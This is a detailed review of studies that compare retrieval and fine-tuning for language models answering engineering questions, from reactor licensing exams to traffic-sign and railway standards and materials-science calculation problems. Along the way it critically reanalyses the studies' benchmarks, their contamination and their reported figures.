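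The software could still have misread an answer letter. It first looked for a phrase such as "the correct answer is B". If it found none, it took the last letter in brackets near the end of the response, or a letter standing alone at the end. If a response reached the 4,096-token limit while the model was still comparing options, the software might have recorded the option under discussion as the answer. Fine-tuning reduces this risk because every training explanation ended with a sentence that matches the first search.

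Part of the 24-point gain may have come from clearer answers. The original model did far better on the 136 questions with a figure than on the 561 without one, while the fine-tuned model did better on those without. The two groups cover different topics, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the fine-tuned model's 78% suggests that the questions without a figure were not unusually hard. Someone would have to read the original model's responses to find out how much of the gain came from clearer answers.

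Training did not improve performance on questions with figures. The original model answered 97 of them correctly, and the five trained configurations answered between 84 and 94. The researchers trained only the part of the model that handles language, not the part that processes images. Retrieval supplied text but no diagrams. The smaller differences could be due to chance, but an engineer who needs help reading a system diagram has no reason, based on these results, to prefer the trained model.

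### Practice questions that resemble the test

Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data does not remove reworded versions. The NRC built each exam from 40 bank questions, five modified bank questions and five new ones. Hwang and colleagues looked for questions similar to the 124 test questions that had no exact match in the banks. They compared short strings of characters and gave each test question a similarity score between 0 and 1.

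Of the 124 questions, 62 had a training question with a similarity above 0.90, and another 31 had one between 0.75 and 0.90. Leaving out these 93 questions changed the best system's accuracy only from 79.77% to 79.80% and raised the number of papers it passed from eight to nine. These figures imply that it got 74 of the 93 right, or 79.6%, about the same as on the rest.

This is less reassuring than it appears, because the other 573 questions may also have had close variants in the training data. The NRC (2020) question bank for pressurised-water reactors contains two questions that ask what distinguishes delayed neutrons. Their opening sentences differ by one word, and they share at least two answer options. If one appeared on a test paper, the software would delete its exact copy from the training data but leave the other question in.

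A better check would compare all 697 questions with the training data and report a separate score for those with no close match. Without this check, it is impossible to tell how many of the 165 extra correct answers from fine-tuning came from training on similar questions. A power company would learn more from testing the model on questions its own engineers had written.

Human candidates can study the question banks, and this practice helps them. The NRC reports that they scored 94–95% on questions taken directly from the banks, in the mid-to-high 80s on modified questions, and in the low-to-mid 70s on new ones. The best system's 79.77% falls between the human results for modified and new questions. This is arguably a fairer comparison than the overall human average of 91%, since the model had not seen exact copies of the questions.

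Hwang and colleagues also suggest that the training questions under-represented some topics on the March 2015 exam for boiling-water reactors. On that exam, the original model scored 3.7 points below its average for that reactor type, but the fine-tuned model scored 10.7 points below its own average. With 14 exams of only 50 questions each, one result this low could easily be chance. The concern is still reasonable, because a fine-tuned model's answer may not indicate that the question lies outside its training.

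### The chunking reversal and RAFT

Fine-tuning changed which type of chunk worked better. The original model answered 16 more questions correctly with heading-based chunks than with fixed ones, while the fine-tuned model answered 15 more with fixed chunks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model without fine-tuning needs a complete explanation of a topic, which a whole section provides. In their explanation, a fine-tuned model has already learned the topic and needs only a particular fact, which is more likely to appear in short, overlapping chunks.

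The experiment also varied the amount of text. Four fixed chunks contain at most 4,000 characters, while four heading-based chunks of average length contain about 5,700. The original model may simply have benefited from the extra text. Whichever explanation is right, a developer should retest chunk settings after training a model, because testing takes much less compute than training.

RAFT, which is meant to teach a model to use relevant passages and ignore distracting ones, did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It uses the same loss, but the model also receives the retrieved passages as input when it predicts each token of the explanation. When both methods were given fixed chunks at test time, RAFT answered 16 fewer questions correctly than ordinary fine-tuning. With heading-based chunks, it answered 15 fewer.

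Hwang and colleagues think the most likely cause is a mismatch in the training examples. Gemini wrote its explanations from three passages chosen by an embedding search, but Gemma saw four chunks chosen by BM25. An explanation could therefore state a fact missing from the passages Gemma saw, which would teach it to make unsupported claims. The team could test this by measuring how much the two sets of passages overlap.

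Some explanations may also have lost their endings, because training examples could not exceed 2,048 tokens and the passages alone could take up most of that. But truncation should have done more harm with the longer heading-based chunks, and the two deficits were almost equal.

RAFT's lower scores may be due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the team trained each version only once. Hwang and colleagues note that RAFT scored lower for both reactor types and both kinds of chunks, but all four comparisons use the same ordinary fine-tuned model. If that one training run happened to go well, RAFT would look worse every time. They acknowledge that this kind of variation could cause differences of two to three points between trained versions. The gain from adding fixed chunks to the fine-tuned model is more certain, because both tests used the same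 weights.

### River standards: a smaller model with training

Yasuno (2026), in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, reports a March 2026 result that seems to favour training more strongly. The test had 100 questions on Japan's River and Sediment Control Technical Standards, which cover levees, dams and sabo dams (barriers that control erosion in mountain streams). A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 3.

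| System | Average score | Rated 3 | Rated 0 or 1 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B model, unaided | 2.29 | 60% | 28% | 2,349 |
| 20B model with graph retrieval | 2.62 | 77% | 13% | 2,452 |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 2.92 | 92% | 0% | 284 |

Yasuno concludes that specialisation matters more than size and that fine-tuning suppresses hallucination better than retrieval. But the experiment changed both the model and the method. Yasuno did not fine-tune the 20B model or give the 8B model retrieval. The experiment also has no score for the 8B model before training, so it can't show how much the training added. Yasuno plans to test a system that combines both methods next.

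The retrieval system also had little information to retrieve. It searched a knowledge graph, which stores items as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links, such as one recording that a sabo dam requires a stability calculation. The graph had 268 links and 200 nodes, of which 141 represented standards, chapters, sections and items in the documents, and 59 represented things like facilities and hazards. The graph did not contain the full text of the standards, so a search could identify the relevant chapter without supplying the requirement itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about retrieval from the documents.

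The training data came from the same graph. For each link, the 20B model used the graph retrieval system to write up to three questions and answers, and 715 pairs remained after near-duplicates were removed. The 8B model therefore learned from the answers of the system it later outperformed. Its training data could contain only what was in the graph or the larger model's weights, including any errors, so its advantage probably comes less from new facts than from a more suitable way of answering.

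Several details support this reading. The unaided 20B model got stuck repeating a phrase in three answers, which scored 0. Half of its answers took between 43.5 and 43.9 seconds to generate, which suggests that many were cut off at a length limit. The fine-tuned model's answers were about an eighth as long.

The scoring could not establish which answers were true. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, received the question, the answer and a scoring guide, but Yasuno doesn't mention giving it a reference answer or text from the standards. It had to judge whether a chapter number or threshold was correct from what it had learned in training. A short, confident answer with a wrong number could have received full marks.

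Yasuno examined ten answers more closely. The unaided 20B model outscored the fine-tuned one on three questions, all of which had a single correct numerical answer, such as a threshold for classifying landslides. Graph retrieval did no better than the fine-tuned model on any of the three. Three hand-picked questions are weak evidence, but this is the kind of value an engineer is most likely to look up in a standard.

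### TCADGPT: when retrieval made a trained model worse

Retrieval sharply lowered a trained model's score in a January 2026 study, *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity*. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained the model for technology computer-aided design (TCAD), the software that simulates how transistors are made and how they behave. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted all of its weights using about 1.5 million questions and answers that DeepSeek V3 had written from manuals, textbooks and training documents. The test had 264 questions with answers from experts.

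| Model | Unaided | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 24.6% | 58.0% |
| TCADGPT-P1&2, after training | 85.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 67.0% |

With retrieval, the error rate of TCADGPT-P1&2, the version trained on both of the project's sets of questions and answers, rose from 14.4% to 36.0%. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that retrieval can "marginally degrade" a specialised model, which understates this loss of 21.6 points, or 57 correct answers. They did not test retrieval with the final version, which had further training in writing simulation scripts.

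They attribute the loss to overly broad retrieval, which brought in text that distracted the model. One question was which equations correspond to two kinds of simulation. Without retrieval, TCADGPT gave the formulas. With retrieval, it answered that they were equations 36 and 38, numbers it had apparently copied from a manual and that are useless to a reader without the same pages.

The example fits the explanation but does not establish it, because the researchers did not vary how much text the system retrieved or check how often it found the right passage. The tendency to cite equation numbers may also have come from the training data. An earlier version of TCADGPT, trained on only one of the two sets, cited "Equation 12" and "Equation 48" when answering almost the same question without any retrieved text.

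Another possible cause is a mismatch between training and use. The training questions and answers were in Chinese and came without supporting passages, while the retrieval system searched English documents and put the results in the prompt. The fine-tuned Gemma had also trained without passages and still gained from them, so unfamiliar prompts cannot be the whole explanation. But Gemma was nearly four times as large, and LoRA had changed it much less than full training changed TCADGPT. Being smaller and more heavily trained, TCADGPT may have lost some of its ability to use new text.

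With retrieval, all three models scored between 58% and 67%. Training had given TCADGPT a 61-point lead over the original Llama, but retrieval cut it to 6 points. The models seem to have relied heavily on the retrieved passages, regardless of what they had learned in training. This reliance helps a model that has learned little about the subject, but it makes a model less accurate if its training covered more than the passages do.

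The unaided score of 85.6% may also somewhat overstate the model's ability. The training questions came from the same kinds of manuals as the test, and Wang and colleagues describe no step to remove training questions that resembled test questions. The instructions given to DeepSeek include a sample question on how to define new dopant types (dopants are impurities added to silicon), and nearly the same question appears among the errors the researchers discuss. The training clearly taught the model a great deal about the software, but the model may not score as well on less familiar questions.

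### ChipNeMo: both methods in a working company

An early industrial project had already combined training and retrieval with better results. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) built an assistant for engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia. They further pre-trained Llama 2 models on about 24 billion tokens, mostly from internal design files, documentation and bug reports. For retrieval, they split 1,800 documents into 67,000 passages. Engineers wrote 88 questions, and human evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 7.

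| Model with 70 billion parameters | Unaided | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with general chat training | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| ChipNeMo with the same chat training | 5.12 | 5.68 |

Both models had the same general chat training, so the rows differ mainly in whether the model had also been trained on Nvidia's material. As in the reactor study, the model with this extra training did better without retrieval than the other model did with it, and the gains from training and retrieval partly overlapped. Training alone added 3.13 points and retrieval alone added 1.47, but the two together added 3.69, less than their sum of 4.60. Retrieval still added 0.56 points to the trained model's score.

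Liu and colleagues also compared questions for which the search found the right passage with those for which it did not. ChipNeMo averaged 6.02 when the search succeeded and 4.78 when it failed, compared with 5.12 on all questions unaided. Three of the four trained versions scored lower after a failed search than their unaided average, while all three models without this training scored higher. The questions with failed searches may have been harder, so these results don't prove that irrelevant text did harm, but they suggest that it is a greater risk for a model that already knows the subject, as in the TCADGPT study.

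The effect of retrieval also depended on the task. Engineers control chip design software with short programs called scripts. In one test, ChipNeMo wrote scripts for two tools, with or without descriptions of the relevant commands. On easy tasks, the descriptions raised its success rate from 49% to 77% for the first tool and from 45% to 84% for the second. On hard tasks, which require combining several commands, engineers rated the scripts from 0 to 10. With the descriptions, the average rating fell from 3.6 to 2.3 for the first tool and from 2.9 to 0.8 for the second. There were only 25 hard tasks for each tool, but the pattern makes sense, because the descriptions supply missing commands but don't show how to combine them.

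### When training is worth the cost

Training also helped more than retrieval in a medical test that held model size fixed. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (April 2026) found that the medical version of a 4B model scored 53.3% without retrieval, compared with 46.4% for the general version. Retrieval made no significant difference to either version's score.

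A month later, *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reported the opposite result, with retrieval significantly more effective than fine-tuning for questions about 3D printing with polymer composites. The paper says fine-tuning likely did poorly because it used raw text without questions and answers. The reactor study, by contrast, trained the model on thousands of worked questions in the same format as the test.

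Training on raw text can work, as ChipNeMo shows, but it may take a great deal of text and computing. Liu and colleagues trained one 13B model on Nvidia's material in two ways. Adjusting all the weights raised its average on multiple-choice tests of chip design from 47.1% to 57.7%. LoRA, which needs much less computing, raised it only to between 49.0% and 49.6%. Training the largest model took about 20,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, not counting data collection.

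A company with many manuals but few worked questions should therefore start with retrieval. If it later trains a model, it should test that model with and without retrieval, because the documents that helped the original model may lower the trained model's score.

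## Design rules, railway specifications and device standards: tables, drawings and cross-references

Retrieval helps only if the retrieved passages contain the whole answer. In an engineering standard, a rule may be in one clause and its exception in another, a value may depend on a column heading on an earlier page, and a dimension may appear only in a drawing. A model can therefore receive a relevant passage, report it accurately and still give an answer that breaks the rules. Researchers have studied this problem using safety regulations, a racing competition's rule book, railway specifications and the US manual on road signs. Much of the evidence comes from test questions the researchers wrote themselves, which limits how far the results apply to other documents.

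### A matching clause that does not apply

*BifrostRAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works through the question of whether US construction safety rules allow a warning line combined with a personal fall arrest system for all leading-edge work. A leading edge is the edge of a floor or roof that moves outward as workers extend it. A warning line is a barrier set back from an edge, and a fall arrest system is a harness tied to an anchor.

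The correct answer is no, because leading-edge work falls under 1926.501(b)(2)(i), which does not permit warning lines. That clause refers to 1926.502(k), which allows alternative plans when the usual systems are not feasible, but 1926.502(k) does not permit warning lines either. Clause 1926.501(b)(10) does permit this combination, but only for roofing work on low-slope roofs. Its wording matches the question almost phrase for phrase, so a search by words or by meaning would probably rank it near the top, and a model that received only this clause could easily answer yes.

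The deciding clause rules out warning lines by leaving them off its list. The term doesn't appear there, so the clause looks less relevant to the question than the misleading one. Other rules have explicit exceptions that are just as easy to miss. For example, scaffold platforms must be at least 18 inches wide, but two sub-clauses permit narrower ones where space is restricted. A chunk that ends after the main rule would lead an inspector to reject a legal scaffold.

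On 93 questions that required several clauses, OpenAI's standard embedding-based retrieval had a precision of 91.1% but a recall of 69.5%, so it missed nearly a third of what it should have returned. Users may find such gaps harder to notice than false statements. BifrostRAG uses two graphs, one linking related terms and one recording the regulation's hierarchy and cross-references. It raised recall to 85.5% and precision to 92.8%. Using a graph does not guarantee better results, since a general-purpose graph system from the database company Neo4j had a recall of only 50.8%.

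### DesignQA: a racing rule book in 2024

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the 140-page rule book of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design, build and race a car. The models are now old, but the comparison between retrieval and giving the model the whole document, across six kinds of task, is still useful. The table shows the scores of GPT-4o, the best model tested.

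| Task | Questions | With retrieval | Whole rule book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule, given its number | 1,192 | 0.186 | 0.885 |
| List all rules on a topic | 30 | 0.376 | 0.424 |
| Name a part highlighted in a CAD image | 31 | 0.525 | 0.540 |
| Say whether a part is visible in an image | 62 | 0.710 | 0.726 |
| Check a drawing's dimensions against a rule | 120 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Check performance data against a rule | 16 | 0.750 | 0.938 |

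The scores for the top three tasks measure overlap with the reference answer, and the others measure accuracy. A perfect score is 1 for every task.

The retrieval system was deliberately simple. It cut the text into 250-token chunks with a 50-token overlap, ranked them by cosine similarity to the question and supplied the top 15, or the top 12 for the two compliance tasks. Fifteen chunks contain at most 3,750 tokens, about 5% of the rule book. Supplying the whole book cost at least ten times as much per question.

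The gap is largest for quoting a rule, which should be the easiest task. This is probably because all 1,192 questions have the same wording apart from the rule number, and embeddings represent numbers like V.3.2.4 poorly. The search may therefore have returned similar chunks whichever rule the question named. BM25 would suit these questions much better, because a rule number is a rare word. When the rule was missing from the supplied text, GPT-4o often said so, while the small open model LLaVA-1.5 invented one.

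Even with the whole rule book, GPT-4o sometimes quoted a neighbouring rule or one with a similar number, such as F.3.2.1 instead of V.3.2.1. When listing rules on a topic, it missed some that contained the search term and others that those rules referred to.

For the dimension task, the team made three drawings for each of 20 rules, two that complied and one that did not, and used each drawing twice. Answering "yes" every time would therefore score 66.7%, although the paper gives its baseline as 50%. With retrieval, GPT-4o got 81 of the 120 questions right, one more than it would have by always answering "yes". With the whole rule book, the paper reports a score of 82.5%, but its breakdown by type of drawing implies about 78%.

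Doris and colleagues describe eleven errors that GPT-4o made when given the whole rule book. Five involved measuring with a scale bar, two required adding or subtracting dimensions, and two came from confusing the parts that a dimension spanned. Of the other two, one came from reading 0.9 as 9 and one from using the wrong rule. Better retrieval could have prevented at most one of the eleven errors.

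The researchers also gave LLaVA-1.5 passages certain to contain relevant text. Its score for quoting rules rose from 0.112 to 0.699, but its accuracy on dimensions rose only from 41% to 48%. They conclude that good retrieval may matter less than the model's own abilities. This conclusion is convincing for LLaVA-1.5, which read drawings badly, but GPT-4o's results show that a stronger model can benefit considerably from the right rule.

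DesignQA's questions are better sourced than most. Software generated the rule quotations directly from the text, and engineers, researchers and members of a student racing team wrote most of the rest and checked one another's work. But the test covers only one rule book, and some tasks have very few questions. For example, the difference of almost 19 points on performance data comes from three questions.

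### Page images and newer models

Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MCERF*, replaced the text search with ColPali, a system that searches images of pages. It divides each page into small patches and computes an embedding for each one. The score of a page is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the question and pⱼ is that of the j-th patch on the page. Each token counts only through its best match, so one matching cell in a table can raise the score of the whole page. The model then receives the page with its layout intact, and a value stays next to its column heading. For questions that name a rule, one version of the system adds BM25.

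With GPT-5-mini answering the questions, MCERF's average score was 32.6% higher than the best earlier retrieval result. That implies an average of about 0.71 to 0.74, depending on how the researchers combined the 2024 scores into a baseline. GPT-4o had already averaged 0.72 when given the whole rule book, so MCERF's main benefit may be reaching a similar score with much less text. The 32.6% gain comes from both better search and a newer model. Three people who worked on DesignQA also worked on MCERF, and MCERF's versions are designed for DesignQA's question types, so it could do worse on another standard.

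Language models still have difficulty with engineering drawings. In *DrawingVQA* (2026), GPT-4o scored 48.9% on real engineering drawings, although earlier studies had found that it scored nearly 90% on construction certification exams. More recent models also perform poorly on professional documents. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest score, 35%, on the leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page for GDP.pdf, a test based on PDFs and requests from experts' work. The test is not specific to engineering, and because it also demands complex reasoning, misread tables and figures explain only some of the failures.

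### Railway specifications and the engineers who use them

Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, asked prospective users at an engineering company to judge a system built for their work, whereas benchmarks like DesignQA grade answers automatically. The system covers three specifications for ERTMS, the European system for managing rail traffic. All three contain long tables and cross-references, and one is 701 pages long.

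Because of confidentiality agreements, the system had to run on the company's own machines, so the team considered only models with up to 7 billion parameters. They chose Zephyr 7B and fine-tuned it on 2,831 questions and answers generated by another model and 665 written by engineers. The system split the specifications into chunks of about 1,000 characters and discarded all images. When the project began in early 2024, the team considered small models too poor at reading images for business use.

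Five testers asked the system 68 prepared questions and then their own. They rated each answer from 1 to 4, consulting the specifications when in doubt. For the prepared questions, they could also see an engineer's answer. The team twice used the testers' reports to improve the system.

| Release | Main changes | Rated 4 | Rated 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedding search, fine-tuned Zephyr | 23% | 44% | 2.2 |
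| 2 | BM25 added, prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | 39% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 3 | Tables stored separately, Gemma 3 4B replaces Zephyr | 62% | 15% | 3.2 |

The averages here are calculated from the full distribution of ratings. The paper gives an average of 1.25 for the first release, which is impossible on a scale of 1 to 4 if 23% of the answers received a 4, though it would almost fit a scale of 0 to 3. With the recalculated averages, the improvement from the first release to the second is about 0.5 points, compared with 1.44 using the published averages.

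For the third release, the team stored each table as its own chunk, with its caption and a short summary written by hand. The caption and summary give the search words to match, since a table of speeds and braking values may contain few of the terms in a question. But the team also changed the model in that release, so the ratings can't be used to tell how much storing tables this way helped.

The testers still found failures with very long tables and with answers that required combining distant clauses. The system could not answer questions about diagrams, because it had no images to search. It was also more likely to hallucinate when the retrieved text was unrelated to the question, and rephrasing did not always help.

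A safeguard rejects an answer if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved chunks is below 0.5. This can catch an off-topic answer, but an answer copied from the wrong clause would be very similar to the retrieved text and would pass.

The final ratings are encouraging for a small model running locally, but they rely heavily on the team's own questions. Testers reused the 68 prepared questions after the developers had responded to earlier failures, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the system with an unaided model or a competing system, and say that privacy requirements prevented them from testing commercial ones. The system improved between releases, but the study doesn't show how much the documents contributed to the model's answers.

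### GEMS-RAG: a graph of the traffic-sign manual

*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang et al., 2026) kept the figures and cross-references that the railway system lost. It used the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US standard for road signs, signals and markings. One test question shows why the cross-references matter. On a multi-lane road with a speed limit of 35 mph, most regulatory signs may use the smaller size meant for single-lane roads, but a STOP sign must still measure 36 by 36 inches. A model that receives the general rule without the exception would recommend a STOP sign that is too small.

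GEMS-RAG stores the manual as a graph with 8,240 nodes and 18,245 links. The nodes include sections, text chunks, figures, tables and traffic devices, and the links record relations such as "cites" and "depicts". Each chunk is stored with its place in the manual's hierarchy and its legal force. The manual labels each provision as a Standard (mandatory), Guidance (recommended), an Option (permitted) or Support (only explanatory).

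The system ranks chunks in two ways, by embeddings and by learned weights for individual words. It then combines the ranks with information from the graph. With the published weights, the score is

score = 1/(κ + r₁) + 0.6/(κ + r₂) + 0.4/(1 + d) + 0.3(w − 1) + 0.2h

Here r₁ and r₂ are the chunk's positions in the two rankings, and κ is a smoothing constant. The distance d is the number of links between the chunk and the nearest item that the question names. The weight w is 1.2 for a Standard, 1.0 for Guidance, 0.9 for an Option and 0.7 for Support. The value h, between 0 and 1, is higher if the question mentions the chunk's part, chapter or section.

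A chunk that cites a table named in the question is one link away from it and gains 0.4/2 = 0.2 points. A Standard gains another 0.06, while Support loses 0.09. At the common setting of κ = 60, first place in both text rankings adds only 1.6/61, or 0.026, so a mandatory rule ranked tenth for relevance would beat a recommendation ranked first. The system therefore needs a reranker, a neural network that reads the question and a chunk together, to reduce 40 candidates to six.

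A separate step determines whether the question needs a figure or table. If so, the system collects the figures and tables cited by the best chunks, searches the images directly and has a model discard the irrelevant ones. After the model writes its answer, software rejects any citation to a section, figure or table that does not exist in the graph. This prevents invented references but does not check whether a real reference supports the claim.

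The test has 150 questions, of which 120 can be answered from the manual and 30 cannot. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 12 models tested, with full credit on 80% of the questions. Full credit required a perfect score for correctness, completeness, faithfulness to the evidence and citations. The model got full credit on 29 of the 30 unanswerable questions and 91 (76%) of the 120 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions may have been easier because many were about things that a sign manual would obviously not contain, such as the number of engineers an agency must employ. Most lost points came from omitted details, including exceptions and thresholds, rather than wrong conclusions.

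Azad and colleagues used three language models to compare GEMS-RAG with BM25, GraphRAG (a graph system) and PaperQA2 (a system designed for scientific papers). GEMS-RAG's overall score was more than 10% higher with every model, and its full-credit rate was about 48 to 50 points above that of the best alternative. The second gain is probably so much larger because full credit is strictly defined. GEMS-RAG attaches a section number to every chunk, and a system without these numbers could answer correctly but lose full credit for an imprecise citation. GraphRAG found relevant evidence less often than BM25, which again suggests that a graph is useful only if it matches the document's structure.

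The team also removed parts of GEMS-RAG to see what each contributed. The overall score, out of 100, fell by 4.65 points without the reranker, but by only 0.22 without the bonus for matching a named part or section and 0.02 without the image filter. The reranker is a standard component that a simpler system could also use, so these results don't show how much of the gain over the other systems comes from the graph.

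GEMS-RAG's results depend more on the team's own test than DesignQA's do. GPT-5.6 helped create the questions and also graded the answers, and people reviewed only the grades for which its confidence was 50% or less. The headline scores include the 30 questions, out of 150, that the team used to configure the system. The manual is public, so Claude Fable 5 may already have known some of the answers, but we can't tell how many without scores for unaided models. GEMS-RAG's lead over BM25 is large enough that it would probably still win on a better test, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

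### Having the model check its own draft

Another approach is to search again after the model has written a draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) describes such a system for engineering design, first presented at a 2025 conference of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The model drafts an answer from retrieved documents, and the system splits the draft into factual claims. The model then writes a verification question for each claim and answers it from the documents, and each claim gets a confidence score. If the score is too low, the system retrieves more documents and tries again, then flags the claim if it still cannot verify it.

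| Method | Precision | Recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification without documents | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval without verification | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

FActScore breaks an answer into small statements and measures the percentage that a source supports. Joseph reports that the combined system improves on both earlier methods by 28%, but that figure applies only to the comparison with self-verification. The gain over retrieval alone is 10.6 points, or 17%. More than a quarter of the combined system's statements still lack support.

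Five mechanical engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, also reviewed a sample of 100 answers. They rated the combined system 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.8 for self-verification without documents. They did not rate retrieval alone, so their scores do not measure what verification adds to it. The paper does not report how many questions the automatic test used or how an unaided model performed. The questions came from a selection of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and an adapted set of short factual questions, so the automatic scores are a poor measure of how well the system interprets a standard. The evidence for this system is therefore weak, although the idea is reasonable.

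Verification can also only compare a claim with the documents the system finds, and a larger test would not remove that limit. Joseph attributes 8% of the errors to outdated standards, a risk wherever clauses change as often as they do between 3GPP releases. If the store holds only the old edition, the check will confirm the old value. In the warning-line example, a model might check whether the rules permit the combination, retrieve the roofing clause again and confirm its mistake. It would be more useful to check whether the clause applies to leading-edge work.

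## Materials and calculation problems: when a missing fact is not the cause

Retrieval can correct an answer only if the error comes from missing information that a document could supply. Questions about standards usually ask for a value or a rule, so the right passage often answers them. Many other engineering questions provide most of the data and ask for a calculation, which a model can get wrong even when it has every fact it needs. In tests on such problems, web search and supplied formulas helped much less than documents did in Connecticut or on telecoms questions.

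### Four causes of a wrong answer

Take an invented problem. A steel bar sits between two rigid walls at 20 °C, and its temperature rises by 50 °C. What compressive stress develops? Steel has a stiffness E of about 200 GPa and expands by a fraction α of about 12 × 10⁻⁶ per degree, so

stress = E × α × temperature rise = 120 MPa

A model could miss this answer in four ways:

| Cause | What the model does | Answer | Likely remedy |
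|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Uses the expansion figure for aluminium, 23 × 10⁻⁶ | 230 MPa | A data sheet |
| Misread problem | Takes 50 °C as the final temperature | 72 MPa | A clearer question |
| Wrong method | Treats the bar as free to expand | 0 MPa | A worked example, if the model recognises that it applies |
| Calculation slip | Misplaces a decimal point | 12 MPa | Running the calculation as code |

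Retrieval is a straightforward remedy only for the missing fact. A textbook passage might also correct the method, but it would do little to fix the other two errors.

### Web search on textbook problems

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines which errors models make most often, using 1,340 problems from ten university textbooks on materials science. The answers are numbers or formulas, so models cannot guess from a list of options. The best of the 11 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 77.4% of the problems that had no images.

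The researchers read some wrong answers and defined five types of error. Four match the causes above, and the fifth is invented content. Gemini 2.0 Flash then sorted the wrong answers by the first error in each.

The team also tested web search with two models. Each model wrote a query, summarised up to five results from a search service, and then answered the question with the summary in its prompt. The table shows the error counts for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

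| Type of error | Unaided | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Misread problem | 136 | 132 |
| Calculation | 124 | 129 |
| Domain knowledge | 118 | 116 |
| Wrong method | 27 | 32 |
| Invented content | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 414 | 420 |

Search made almost no difference. No count changed by more than five, which could easily be chance. Even if search had removed all 118 knowledge errors and caused no new ones, 296 of the 414 errors would have remained. The exact split is uncertain because the model sorted its own mistakes and an answer can contain several. With DeepSeek-V3, search again did not reduce knowledge errors, although the model misread fewer problems.

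Zhang and colleagues suggest that the searches did not reliably find correct and useful information. In one problem, the model had to calculate the fraction of each type of molecular unit in a rubbery plastic that is 35% ethylene and 65% propylene by weight. Ethylene units weigh 28 grams per mole and propylene units 42, so 100 grams of the plastic contain 1.25 moles of ethylene units and 1.55 moles of propylene units, which gives fractions of 0.447 and 0.553. DeepSeek-V3 got this right without search. With search, it calculated the same fractions, then replaced them with 0.220 and 0.780 from its search summary, reasoning that those figures must have come from another method. They correspond to about 16% ethylene by weight, so they cannot describe the plastic in the problem.

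In the study's example of a successful search, the model wasn't missing a fact either. The problem gives the toughness K of two ceramics, which inspection guarantees have no flaws larger than 25 micrometres. The highest safe stress is K/√(πa), where a is a measure of crack size. DeepSeek-V3 without search took a as half the flaw size and got 479 MPa for silicon carbide. With search, it used the full 25 micrometres and got 339 MPa, the textbook's answer.

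Zhang and colleagues count the unaided answer as a misreading, but the question is ambiguous. By convention, *a* is half the length of a crack inside the material but the full depth of a crack at the surface. The textbook's choice is safer because it gives the lower stress. Search may have helped by showing what flaw size usually means in such problems.

Letting models write and run Python programs changed their accuracy more than search did, but not always for the better. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.9% to 69.5%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 70.7% to 61.7%. Running code reduced calculation errors in every model tested, so writing programs evidently led GPT-4.1 to make more errors of other kinds.

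### What supplying the formulas changes

When a web search fails, we can't tell whether the right facts would have helped. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *EngiBench* by writing the facts into the questions. They tested 16 models on two levels of problems with definite answers. Level 1 problems, such as finding the energy a 200-watt drone uses in half an hour, take one step. Level 2 problems, such as deciding whether the drone's battery will last for a trip that is partly uphill, take several.

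A language model rewrote each problem in three ways, and people checked the rewrites. The first version changed the wording, the numbers or both. The second listed the formulas, constants and unit conversions needed. The third kept only the mathematics. The table shows average accuracy.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Changed wording or values | 81.5% | 61.6% |
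| Formulas and constants supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Pure mathematics | 89.4% | 79.2% |

With the knowledge supplied, accuracy was 2.6 points higher than on the original problems at Level 1 and 2.0 points higher at Level 2. Zhou and colleagues instead compare it with accuracy on the changed version, which gives gains of 4.0 and 7.0 points. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the instructions for rewriting the problems were to make them "as difficult as possible". For the same reason, the lower scores on the changed version do not prove that models had memorised the originals.

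Either way, the gains are small for such favourable conditions. The list contained exactly what the problem required and nothing irrelevant, which most searches could not match. It also revealed part of the method, since a model given only Ohm's law is unlikely to apply a different one.

The weakest models benefited most from the supplied knowledge. On Level 2, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by 16.6 points from its score on the changed version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.4 points. Similarly, in the telecoms results, retrieval added least to the models with the highest unaided scores.

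The pure mathematics version supplies the engineering reasoning as well as the facts. One original problem describes a platform 2 metres wide that sinks 0.01 metres into water under a load of 60 kilograms, and asks for its length. The rewritten problem asks for the value of 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1,000). Whoever wrote that expression had already interpreted the situation, recalled the density of water and applied Archimedes' principle, so the model only has to calculate the answer, 3.

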